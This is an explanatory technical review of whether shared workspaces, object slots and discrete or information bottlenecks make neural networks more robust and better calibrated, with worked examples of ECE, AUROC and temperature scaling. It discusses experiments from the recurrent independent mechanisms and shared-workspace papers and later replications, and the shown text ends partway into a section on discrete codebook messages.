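# Do shared workspaces, object slots and other bottlenecks make neural networks more robust and better calibrated?

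## What workspaces, slots and bottlenecks are, and how reliability is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing vectors, which are lists of numbers, through layers of simple operations whose strengths it learns from data. Most current designs let their parts exchange information freely. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each position in a text can draw on many other positions at every layer. A smaller family of designs restricts this exchange. These networks consist of modules (also known as specialists), each of which has its own state and does part of the computation. The modules can exchange information only through a bottleneck, which carries a limited amount of it. The bottleneck may be a small shared memory, a few vectors that each represent one object, or a short discrete code.

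Researchers who build such networks hope that the networks will keep performing well when the data change, that their parts will agree with one another, and sometimes that their stated confidence will be easier to trust. These properties are measured separately, and a network can have one without the others.

### The workspace idea

The shared-memory version of the design comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988 as an account of consciousness. Only its layout matters here. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, describes them as competing and cooperating for access to a common workspace, which sends the winning coalition's content to all the others. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory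 (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, trace the term "global workspace" to artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could work on one problem.

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, turned the theory into a simulated network and tested it on the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Direct connections from input to response handled the easy versions with little workspace activity. When the task switched to the conflicting version, the network made a series of errors, and workspace activity rose before settling into a pattern that amplified the colour signal and suppressed the word. At any moment, only some inputs could enter the workspace and only one pattern could be active in it.

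Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put the capacity of the human workspace at one to four unrelated items and suggest that this limit may be the trade-off for making an item available throughout the brain. Network designers usually make the stronger claim that the limit is itself useful because it forces modules to specialise and to share a common format, though the brain theory doesn't guarantee this.

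### Attention

Most of these networks decide what enters the bottleneck by attention, the operation at the core of the transformer. For each receiver of information the network computes a query vector, which encodes what to look for. For each sender it computes a key, which the query can match, and a value, which is the content to pass on. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the result is

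Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds one matching score for every pair of receiver and sender. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates a receiver's scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The receiver gets the average of the values under those weights.

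If three modules have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so even the worst match contributes. A stricter variant, the top-k softmax, keeps only the k highest scores. With k = 2, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

A designer can turn this operation into a shared workspace by using a few memory vectors as the receivers in one attention step and the senders in the next, as *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) does. In the first step, modules write to the memory, and attention acts as the selector, which determines which modules may write and with what weight. The second step, the broadcast, sends the memory's contents to every module. The number of memory vectors limits capacity, as does k if the designer sets it, but soft attention alone does not.

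### Few vectors, few symbols, few bits

Bottlenecks differ in what they limit. The most common kind allows only a few vectors. Shared workspaces are of this kind, and so is slot attention, a method that divides an image among a small set of vectors, or slots, each meant to hold one object. Limiting the number of vectors only loosely limits the amount of information. One vector of 64 numbers at 32-bit precision has room for 2,048 bits, so a network could encode two objects in it.

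A discrete bottleneck allows only a few symbols. The network keeps a learned list of vectors, called the codebook, and replaces each outgoing vector with the nearest entry. If the codebook has 512 entries, one symbol carries at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits, and a message of four symbols carries at most 36. A small disturbance to an outgoing vector leaves the nearest entry, and so the message, unchanged, but a slightly larger one switches it to a different entry.

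The last kind puts a price on bits. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, describe a classifier that turns an input X into a noisy code Z and predicts the label Y from the code alone. Training aims to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the label. The second charges for everything the code retains about the input, at a rate that the constant β sets. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so the method substitutes a bound. In place of I(Z; X) it charges for the "rate", which measures how far the distribution of codes for one input lies from a reference distribution that all inputs share.

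For example, if the code is a single number, the reference might be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input whose codes follow that curve has a rate of zero, and its code carries no information about the input. An input whose codes cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a rate of about 5.5 bits. A network trained with this penalty can still use many bits for a particular input, but the penalty grows with the number of bits, so the network tends to use them only where they improve the prediction.

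A network can combine the three kinds, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a workspace of eight unconstrained vectors may carry far more information than a single vector trained with a heavy penalty on the number of bits it carries.

### Six outcomes that go by the name of reliability

Researchers use "robust" and "reliable" to describe at least six different results. In this report, robustness means how well a network maintains its performance under the first three changes below.

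| Outcome | What the experimenter does | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Tests on data that differ from the training data in content or source | Accuracy on the shifted data, and the drop from ordinary test data |
| Tolerance of corrupted inputs | Adds blur, static, cloud or gaps to the input | Accuracy as the corruption grows |
| Tolerance of internal noise | Disturbs states or messages inside the network | Accuracy as the disturbance grows |
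| Consistency | Presents the same content in another form or modality, such as a picture and its caption | Share of cases with compatible outputs |
| Calibration | Compares stated confidence with the observed rate of being right | Expected calibration error |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Mixes ordinary inputs with inputs from elsewhere | AUROC of a warning score |

The first row covers several tests. Suppose a network has learned from pictures of red cubes and blue spheres, with at most six shapes per picture. A blue cube is then a new combination of familiar parts, a picture with ten shapes has a new object count, and the same shapes under orange street lighting have a new appearance. Object slots have an obvious bearing on combinations and counts but not on lighting, so success on one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) test is weak evidence about the others.

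Corruption tests are popular because a short program can add noise to any existing test set. But in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution that findings from synthetic changes do not always hold for natural ones. They tested changes of scanner, staining protocol, population and geography across eight tasks. Internal noise differs from input corruption because it enters after the early layers, and a broadcast can carry it to every module at once. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a model names the same wrong city for a landmark from both the photograph and the caption.

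AUROC, the measure in the last row, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs or how well it detects the model's own mistakes. These tasks differ because an odd-looking handbag may still be easy to classify, while a typical shirt may look like a coat. Alemi and colleagues measured both on a network trained to classify small pictures of clothing. For detecting mistakes, the entropy of the class probabilities (how spread out they are) had an AUROC of 0.912 in the bottleneck network and 0.913 in an ordinary one. The bottleneck network's rate did worse, at 0.847. The rate was better at telling handwritten digits from clothing, with an AUROC of 0.927 against 0.732 for the ordinary network's entropy. On clothing pictures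 flipped left to right, a subtler change, the rate reached 0.687 and the ordinary network's entropy 0.660.

### Calibration, with a worked example

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute

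ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, acc is the share of the bin that is right, and conf is the bin's average confidence.

For example, a model might make 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the first group right, an accuracy of 0.8, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It gets 24 of the second group right, an accuracy of 0.6, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

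Halving every confidence, so that 0.9 becomes 0.45 and 0.6 becomes 0.3, widens the gaps between confidence and accuracy to 0.35 and 0.3 and raises the ECE to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.33. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stays at about 0.62, because halving doesn't change the order of the predictions. A claim that an architecture "knows when it is wrong" may therefore rest on good ranking or on good calibration, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

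Conversely, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in deciding which answers to check. The model above is right 72 times in 100. If it attached a confidence of 0.72 to every answer, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Beyond Accuracy* that a predictor which gives the base rate for every input can satisfy calibration.

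ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 50 predictions at confidence 0.9 and on 35 of 50 at confidence 0.6. With two bins, the ECE is 0.1. With a single bin, it is zero, because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. It needs no bins, and it improves when a model separates more likely outcomes from less likely ones. Applied to whether each prediction is right, the Brier score is 0.198 for the original 100 predictions and 0.202 for the uniform 0.72. Lower is better, so the original predictions do slightly better on the Brier score, even though their ECE is worse.

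Networks that are equally well calibrated on familiar data can also differ widely in calibration when the data are corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, on satellite and aerial images. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same colour channels, those pretrained on Earth imagery had an ECE of 0.023 on clean pictures, and those pretrained on everyday photographs had almost the same, 0.024. Under simulated cloud at severity level 3, ECE rose to 0.44 for the Earth-imagery encoders and 0.25 for the others. Across the study, the Earth-imagery encoders' vectors changed less under corruption than the others' did, but lost just as much information about the task. A stable internal state is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness, since it can mean either that the network has filtered out a disturbance or that it has stopped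 responding to the input.

### Temperature scaling, the cheap baseline

Any claim that an architecture improves calibration has to compete with a fix that takes a fraction of a second. A classifier produces one raw score, a logit, for each class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax:

confidence = max softmax(z / T)

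A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. The engineer keeps the trained network fixed and chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in a held-out validation set. Accuracy stays the same because dividing the logits by T never changes which one is largest. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer, 100-category image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%.

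Temperature scaling therefore belongs in comparisons between architectures as well as in deployed systems. One network may look better calibrated than another only because its logits are smaller. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats this overall level of confidence as a confounder that can hide real trends between models, and temperature scaling removes it. If a bottleneck's advantage disappears after both networks' temperatures are fitted, the bottleneck improved calibration only by changing the overall level of confidence, which adjusting a single parameter can also do.

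Temperature scaling has two weaknesses. The first is that, with more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. At T = 1, logits of 3, 2.9 and −10 give a top probability of 0.52, below the 0.58 from logits of 1, 0 and 0. At T = 10 the order reverses, with 0.44 for the first input and 0.36 for the second. When Alemi and colleagues ran their ordinary network at a temperature of 100, its AUROC for detecting mistakes fell from 0.913 to 0.747, although its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits rose from 0.732 to 0.889. They did not fit that temperature for calibration, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does mean that ranking needs to be checked separately after scaling.

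The second weakness, which is more serious for this subject, is that Guo and colleagues assume the validation and test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under distribution shift. In the satellite study, temperature scaling could not counteract the loss of calibration under corruption. A more elaborate method, a Gaussian-process probe, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. An architecture that stayed calibrated under shift without becoming less calibrated on clean data would offer something temperature scaling does not.

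### What a fair test needs

The basic requirement is a matched control, a comparison model with the same data, size and training that lacks only the structure being tested. This is hard to achieve because adding a bottleneck usually changes several things at once. In the clothing experiment, for example, the bottleneck network compressed each picture into a code of three numbers, added noise to the code, was trained with a penalty on bits, and used a mixture of five classifiers to read the result. The ordinary network fed 128 features straight into one classifier. Any of those differences could account for a gain. A control that kept the noisy three-number code and the mixture but set β to zero would have isolated the effect of the penalty.

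A useful second control for a shared workspace keeps the common memory but makes it wide. If the wide version does as well as the narrow one, the benefit comes from sharing a memory, not from limiting its size. Goyal and colleagues included similar controls, such as a transformer that replaces the write and broadcast steps with two rounds of ordinary attention.

A test also needs several seeds, meaning repeated training runs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With one run of each architecture, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead is very weak evidence of a real difference. Five runs of each reduce the standard error to about 0.95 points. Accuracy under shift often varies more between runs than ordinary accuracy does, so tests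 under shift, which matter most here, tend to need the most runs.

Finally, researchers must not use the shifted test data for tuning. If they use it to choose the number of slots, the size of the codebook, β or T, the test no longer measures how the model handles an unfamiliar distribution. Roschewitz and colleagues chose the strength of their training methods on ordinary data only and then kept it fixed, because nobody has the shifted data in advance. They also checked the effect of extra data. One recent calibration method had used a small set of unrelated images that its rivals never received, so they gave the rivals the same images and also ran the new method without them. The extra images helped whichever method received them, and the newer methods did not necessarily do much better than the simple ones.

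## The view that modules should share a narrow workspace

The case for a narrow workspace starts from the claim that a scene consists mostly of processes that run independently and only occasionally affect one another. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, give the example of two balls that move independently until they collide. They expect a network of separate modules that seldom interact to cope better with change, because a change in the world usually affects only a few processes. If each process has its own module, most of the modules still fit the new situation.

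An ordinary recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time, carrying forward a single state vector. It can represent separate processes only with difficulty, because keeping k processes fully apart would require training to push a fraction (k − 1)/k of the connections within the state to exactly zero. For six processes, that is five sixths of the connections. Goyal and colleagues instead build the separation into the network before training.

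### Modules that compete for the input

The 2019 network usually has six modules, each a small recurrent network with its own weights and state. Every time step has four stages:

1. Each module computes a query from its state and matches it against keys computed from the current input. The network adds one empty element, a row of zeros, to the input.
2. The network ranks the modules by how little attention they pay to the empty element, and activates a fixed number of them. If four modules put 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 of their attention on the empty element and two may be active, the first two win.
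3. The active modules update their states with what they have read. The others keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, including the idle ones, which may hold something useful from earlier.

The modules do not share a memory yet and instead read from one another directly in the last stage. The bottleneck is at the input, which only the winning modules can use.

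Most of the tests change something specific between training and testing. In the copying task, the network receives ten random digits, then a run of blanks, and must then reproduce the digits. The networks were trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. Error is measured as cross-entropy, which is zero when the network gives every correct digit a probability of 1. All the networks reached 0.00 with 50 blanks. With 200, the modular network stayed at 0.00 in each of four configurations, while a transformer scored 0.54 and an LSTM, the standard recurrent network, scored 3.56 with 600 units and 4.32 with 300. The proposed explanation is that modules holding the digits can stay idle during the blanks, so the digits aren't overwritten.

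The ablations, which removed one component at a time, support only part of that explanation. A version with a single module of 512 units and no competition for the input had an error of 0.2 at 200 blanks. That is far closer to the full network than to the LSTM, so most of the advantage over the LSTM doesn't depend on having several modules. (Even a single module can attend to its own state, which an LSTM cannot do.) Competition does seem to remove the small error that remains. With nine modules, the error was 0.00 when three, four or five could be active and 0.24 when all nine were. Communication between modules mattered more. Without it, six-module networks had errors between 0.56 and 5.0 and didn't fully learn even the 50-blank version.

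In a second test, the network read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. It was trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels, which took 196 steps to read, and tested on larger ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
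| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

At 19 by 19 pixels, the network with four active modules beat the transformer by more than 20 points, although the transformer had been slightly ahead at 16 by 16. If competition caused this advantage, accuracy should fall steadily as more modules become active. It does at 16 by 16, but at the two larger sizes the network with five active modules did worse than the one with six, and at 19 by 19 it also did worse than the LSTM. With three runs and no reported spread, it is unclear whether this is chance. Even the best network misread more than 60% of the largest digits, so it was robust only relative to the other networks.

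The cleanest comparison comes from a supplementary experiment on noise, in which Goyal and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert controlling a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, from images. At test time they disturbed the robot's joints. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The modular network's reward fell from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of its six modules active, and from 5,500 to 2,700 with all six active. The two modular networks differed only in how many modules could be active, so this is close to a matched control. The result suggests that competition between modules improves robustness more than modularity alone, since the network with all six modules active did little better than the LSTM.

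Other tests also favor the modular network but don't isolate the cause of its advantage. After training on scenes with four bouncing balls, it predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's units from 256 to 512 barely changed the gap. For English-to-German translation, the researchers trained the models on parliamentary and news text and tested them on transcribed talks. The modular network scored 23.71 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 22.89 for a transformer and 21.32 for an LSTM with a comparable number of parameters. Training on French as well raised the modular network's score to 24.23 and lowered the LSTM's to 20.37.

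It is less clear whether the modules specialised in anything a person would recognise. In one experiment, each module received only one of six horizontal strips of the image, and four modules could be active at a time. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those whose strips contained a ball. This match weakened as prediction improved, probably because a network that can predict the balls' motion needs less visual input about them. In another experiment, the researchers silenced one module at a time in networks that generated video. The remaining modules still worked reasonably well in networks with two of four modules active, but with three active, the modules had come to depend on one another. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers judged the results by looking at the generated frames. Controlled studies of modularity have since examined whether ordinary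 training finds a useful division of labour at all.

### From pairwise messages to a common memory

Two years later, several of the same researchers replaced the direct exchange between modules with a shared workspace. Goyal and colleagues argue that independent modules still need to coordinate, and that a narrow common channel helps in two ways. Modules must compete to write to it because its capacity is limited, which pushes each one to specialise in what it does best. They must also learn a common format, since all messages pass through the same memory.

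They illustrate this with driving. A warning may come from a module that handles sound or one that handles vision, and it has to override the normal steering either way. If each pair of modules learned its own code, the steering module might not respond properly to a warning from a module that had rarely sent it signals in training. With a common format, even an unfamiliar event, such as a thud under the wheels, can produce a signal that the steering module is already trained to use.

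The method first gives each module a state. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a position. The method treats each position as a module, whose initial state is an encoding of its patch. In the recurrent version, the modules first compete for the input, as in the 2019 network, and only the winners may write to the workspace.

The write step is the attention operation with the memory slots as receivers. Let R be a matrix with one row for each module's state, and M a matrix with one row for each slot. The candidate for the new memory is

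M′ = softmax((M W_q)(R W_k)ᵀ / √d) R W_v

where W_q, W_k and W_v are learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The queries come from the memory itself, so what a slot already holds affects what it takes in next. For each slot, the softmax weights over the modules sum to one, so a larger share for one module leaves less for the others.

With an ordinary softmax, the modules compete but all of them write to some degree, whereas a top-k softmax lets only k modules write. The recurrent version also adds the old slots to R as extra rows, so a slot can draw on existing memory as well as new messages.

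The formula also explains why designers expect a common format. The same W_v transforms every module's state, and each slot stores a weighted average of the results. That average is useful only if each coordinate means roughly the same thing whichever module it came from. This encourages a common format but doesn't guarantee one, because a network with enough slots could give different modules different slots and so keep several private formats.

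The candidate doesn't simply overwrite the old memory. The network computes two sets of gates, I and F, from the old memory and an average over the modules' inputs. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, and the update is

M_new = I × tanh(M′) + F × M_old

with the multiplication done entry by entry. The tanh function squeezes the candidate into the range from −1 to 1. If an entry of the old memory is 0.5, the squeezed candidate is 1, the input gate I is 0.2 and the forget gate F is 0.9, the new entry is 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. An input gate near 0 and a forget gate near 1 would preserve the old content almost exactly.

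In the broadcast step, the roles reverse and the modules are the receivers. Module k gives slot j the attention weight s_kj and adds the resulting mixture of the slots' contents to its state:

h_k ← h_k + Σⱼ s_kj m_j W_v′

Here h_k is the module's state, m_j is slot j, and W_v′ is a second learned matrix. Modules that lost the competition to write also receive the broadcast. All modules read the same memory, but each takes its own mix of the slots. Each module then does its own processing, and the cycle repeats at the next time step or, in a transformer, at the next layer. For text, where a position must not use later words, the network can keep a separate copy of the workspace for each position.

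### The cost, and how the design differs from its relatives

The workspace also saves computation. One of the tests used images of 64 by 64 pixels split into patches of 4 by 4, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 positions. Ordinary attention scores every position against every other, which takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 scores per attention operation. With eight slots, the write step takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 scores and the broadcast takes another 2,048, for a total of 4,096, or a sixteenth as many. With 1,024 patches it would be a sixty-fourth, because the number of pairwise scores grows with the square of the number of positions, while the number of workspace scores grows in proportion to it.

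The saving depends on having many more positions than slots, which isn't always the case in the experiments. For video, Goyal and colleagues reduced each clip to ten positions and again used eight slots, so the workspace needs 160 scores, compared with 100 for pairwise attention. Eight slots for ten positions is also not much of a bottleneck, so success on video is weak evidence for the value of a very narrow channel.

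The Set Transformer, a related design, also passes information through a small set of vectors. These trained vectors, called inducing points, collect information from all the positions, and the positions then read the result. The inducing points are fixed once training ends, and the network doesn't carry the collected information from one layer to the next. A workspace slot, by contrast, selects information based on what it has already stored about the current input.

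The Perceiver does most of its processing in a small array of vectors that repeatedly reads from the input. It doesn't keep a state for each input position and send results back to those states. In a shared workspace, the modules do most of the processing and use the memory to coordinate.

### Results with the workspace

The best evidence for robustness in this line of work comes from the 2019 tests, because most of them changed the data between training and use. But the modules in that network still communicated in pairs, not through a shared workspace. The workspace experiments mainly measure accuracy and speed of learning on data similar to the training data.

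The video test used CATER, a dataset in which objects move around a grid of 36 cells and sometimes cover one another. The network must predict which cell a particular object ends up in. A transformer with a soft-competition workspace was right 71.33% of the time, compared with 70.83% for the plain transformer, with reported spreads of 0.34 and 0.44 points. If these spreads are standard deviations over five runs each, the lead of 0.5 points is about two standard errors, or about one and a half if there were only three runs. The workspace probably did no harm, but the evidence that it helped is weak.

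In the same test, top-k competition with five writers scored 71.07%, slightly below soft competition, so excluding half of the positions from writing brought no visible benefit. The Set Transformer scored 65.3%, well below the plain transformer, so passing information through a few vectors can evidently hurt performance. The workspace's advantage over the Set Transformer may come from its persistent memory rather than its small size.

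Goyal and colleagues report that the workspace transformer learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the baselines on two tasks with still images. In one, the model must decide whether three clusters of points form an equilateral triangle. In the other, Sort-of-CLEVR, it answers questions about individual coloured shapes or how they relate to each other. Both tasks suit a bottleneck because most of the image is irrelevant to the answer.

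The direct evidence for specialisation comes from a task in which the network generates images of four handwritten digits side by side. The baseline was a transformer that divides each position's state among four mechanisms. When these communicated in pairs, the same mechanism was active for every pixel. When they shared a workspace of two slots instead, one mechanism handled the central parts of the digits, another the gaps between them, and a third the areas above and below. The loss on test images fell from 0.000050 to 0.000042. The activation maps cover only four images, but they show the kind of division the argument predicts.

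The effect of the workspace's size is clearest in the bouncing-balls task. The researchers added a workspace to SCOFF, an earlier modular network of theirs, and varied the number of slots. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the same items, to measure how well the network kept the balls apart. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. The last column gives the mean squared error of the predictions, where lower is better.

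| Workspace | ARI | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise communication) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

This is the strongest result in favour of limited capacity. The ten-slot network was barely better than the one with no workspace. If a shared memory were all that mattered, it should have done at least as well as the five-slot network. Most studies lack a control with a wide memory, and this experiment comes close to providing one.

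It also exposes a practical problem, because the network did worse with two slots than with no workspace, and the theory doesn't predict that five to eight is the right range. The researchers found that range by trying different numbers. A designer who expects the data to change would have to hope that the best number stays the same, which the experiment doesn't test. Performance also drops more between eight slots and ten than a small increase in capacity would suggest. Training may have settled on a different solution, in which case the number of slots matters partly through its effect on training.

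Goyal and colleagues also added a workspace to the 2019 network and tested it on longer predictions. The network saw ten frames of moving balls and then predicted the next 35. Over five random seeds, it predicted the motion more accurately than the version without a workspace, and the advantage grew with the length of the prediction and the number of balls. This fits the idea that a shared memory helps modules track which balls will collide.

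Of the workspace tests, the Atari experiment comes closest to testing a change of environment. The researchers trained the modular network, with and without a workspace, on one of three games and then on one of twelve others, for 10 million steps each, which gave 36 pairs of games. The median ratio of the score with a workspace to the score without one was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second, and the means were 1.16 and 1.15. The researchers attribute the gains to better transfer to the new game and less interference with the old one. But the network continued to learn on the second game, so the experiment tested how well it adapts to new data, not how a finished network behaves on data it was never trained on.

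None of these experiments measures calibration. Both papers use cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, but a network can improve its cross-entropy by being right more often without becoming better calibrated.

### Ablations and a re-implementation

Goyal and colleagues used the Sort-of-CLEVR questions to test two possible reasons for the workspace's success. The first is that the memory persists from layer to layer, so each slot can build on what it has stored. When they reset the memory at every layer, the network learned much more slowly. The second is that a slot mixes messages from several modules before any module reads it, which a single round of pairwise attention doesn't do. When they imitated this mixing by running ordinary attention twice in every layer, accuracy was clearly lower than with the workspace.

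The second result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the workspace performs better only because it has two rounds of communication. It does not show whether the remaining advantage comes from the memory's small size, its persistence or its common format, since repeated attention lacks all three.

Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), an independent group, later rebuilt the shared-workspace transformer using the settings its designers recommended. In *Associative Transformer*, they compared it and several other networks with their own. The table gives accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

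| Network | Parameters in the image tests | Relational questions | Triangles | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace, 4 layers with common weights | 2.2 million | 73.43 | 91.66 | 75.31 |
| Shared workspace, 8 layers with separate weights | 16.6 million | not reported | 81.78 | 72.49 |
| Plain vision transformer, small | 14.9 million | 51.75 | 99.47 | 79.53 |
| Plain vision transformer, large | 85.7 million | 63.35 | 99.63 | 83.82 |

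The workspace network kept its advantage on relational questions, scoring ten points higher than a transformer with many times more parameters. On questions about single objects, it scored 96.31%, against 99.73% for the large transformer. Its advantage on triangles reversed. One reason may be training time, because the original experiment ran for 200 passes through the data and Sun and colleagues normally used 100. Another may be that the plain transformer in the original comparison used the same weights in every layer, which limits what it can learn, while the transformers in the new comparison did not.

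Most of the models differ too much in size for a fair comparison, but those in the second and third rows are close, and there the plain transformer did better on both image tasks. Making the workspace network larger did not consistently improve it either, which is a concern for using the design at scale. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival design, so they had little reason to tune the older one further. Even so, their results suggest that a workspace helps with tasks about relations between a few objects, not with vision in general.

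Their own network also has a small memory with top-k competition, and its ablations help to separate the effects of the parts. The full version averaged 79.70% on three image tasks. Replacing the top-k selection with dense attention and keeping the rest lowered the average to 73.75%. Removing the whole workspace layer, which left an ordinary transformer, lowered it only to 77.40%. The layer clearly needs its bottleneck to work properly, but the full version scored only 2.3 points higher than the ordinary transformer.

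Resetting the memory at the start of each pass through the training data lowered the score by only 0.6 points. This small drop doesn't contradict the earlier finding about persistence because, unlike the original workspace, this memory stores patterns learned across many images and stays fixed at test time.

### Whether a trained network uses its workspace

Later researchers have applied the idea in other settings. In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to navigate a realistic 3D environment by sound, and tested a wide range of workspace sizes to study how the bottleneck affects attention. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) address sequences longer than those in training, on which several standard architectures fail, and propose using a workspace to chain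 simple operations. Other work restricts communication between modules further by making the messages discrete.

All of these designs assume that a network with a workspace will learn to use it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tested that assumption on small language models. In the paper's main design, one module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. The question "Where is the football?" requires both facts, so information has to cross the workspace.

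He and Wu test the network by moving a message from one input to another. In the first input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. They run the network on the first input and ask where the football is, but replace the message about who holds it with the one from the second input. If the network doesn't use the message, it answers "room". If the message contains the answer and the receiving module only passes it on, the network answers "kitchen". If the receiving module combines the message with people's locations in the first input, it looks up Bill's location and the network answers "hospital".

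Across four trained models, the answer matched the third possibility in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, against 0.4% when nobody altered the message. These modules divided the work as workspace designers intend, but the architecture didn't ensure that they would. He and Wu trained two further models that differed only in their data. For one, they scrambled the receiving module's own records during training, so that the module could not rely on them. That model passed on a finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the two sources in all 512. Both models were almost always right, and both failed when the researchers cut the channel, so the difference between them did not show up in tests of accuracy or ablation.

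In a third design, four modules competed to write to the workspace over four rounds of communication, but one module could read all the records. Erasing every message that the modules received still left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, because one module had learned to do the whole task. Modules in the recurrent networks of 2019 and 2021 may be able to do the same, since each can attend to any part of the input. This is harder in a vision transformer, where each position starts with only its own patch of the image.

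A narrow channel therefore cannot force modules to specialise when one module has all the information it needs. Designers can avoid this situation by splitting the information between modules, as He and Wu did in their main models, but they must then know in advance how the task divides.

He and Wu also examined a slot-based workspace modelled on the 2021 design, and a version with fixed writing weights that gave every module the same share at all times. They found that messages in both affected answers in the same way as in their main models. In those small networks, the receiving modules made good use of the workspace without any competition to write to it.

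## The view that messages between modules should be discrete

A shared workspace encourages modules to use a common format but doesn't guarantee one. Several researchers behind the workspace designs therefore proposed restricting modules to exchanging vectors from a short shared list. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) compares this list to the vocabulary of a language. Two people may picture different animals when they hear "cat", but the shared word still lets them talk about cats.

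Proponents of discrete messages expect a small vocabulary to be easier for modules to learn than an unlimited range of vectors. They also expect that, because the symbols recur, a module in a new situation will still receive messages it learned to use in training, even from a module it has rarely exchanged messages with.

### How the codebook works

The method takes a message h of m numbers, cuts it into G segments of equal length, and replaces each segment with the nearest of the L code vectors in a codebook. For example, suppose h is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 1.1), G is 2, and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The segment (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0) and the segment (−0.1, 1.1) becomes (0, 1), so the receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1). Every segment of every message uses the same codebook.

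With L code vectors and G segments, there are L^G possible messages, so adding segments increases that number much faster than adding code vectors does. One segment with 16 code vectors allows 16 messages. Doubling the code vectors allows 32, while doubling the segments allows 256.

Choosing the nearest code vector blocks ordinary training, because a small change to a segment usually leaves the choice the same and so gives no gradient. The method gets around this by copying the gradient at the code vector straight back to the segment it replaced. It also adds two terms to the loss:

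loss = task loss + (1/G) Σᵢ ( ‖sg(sᵢ) − eᵢ‖² + β ‖sᵢ − sg(eᵢ)‖² )

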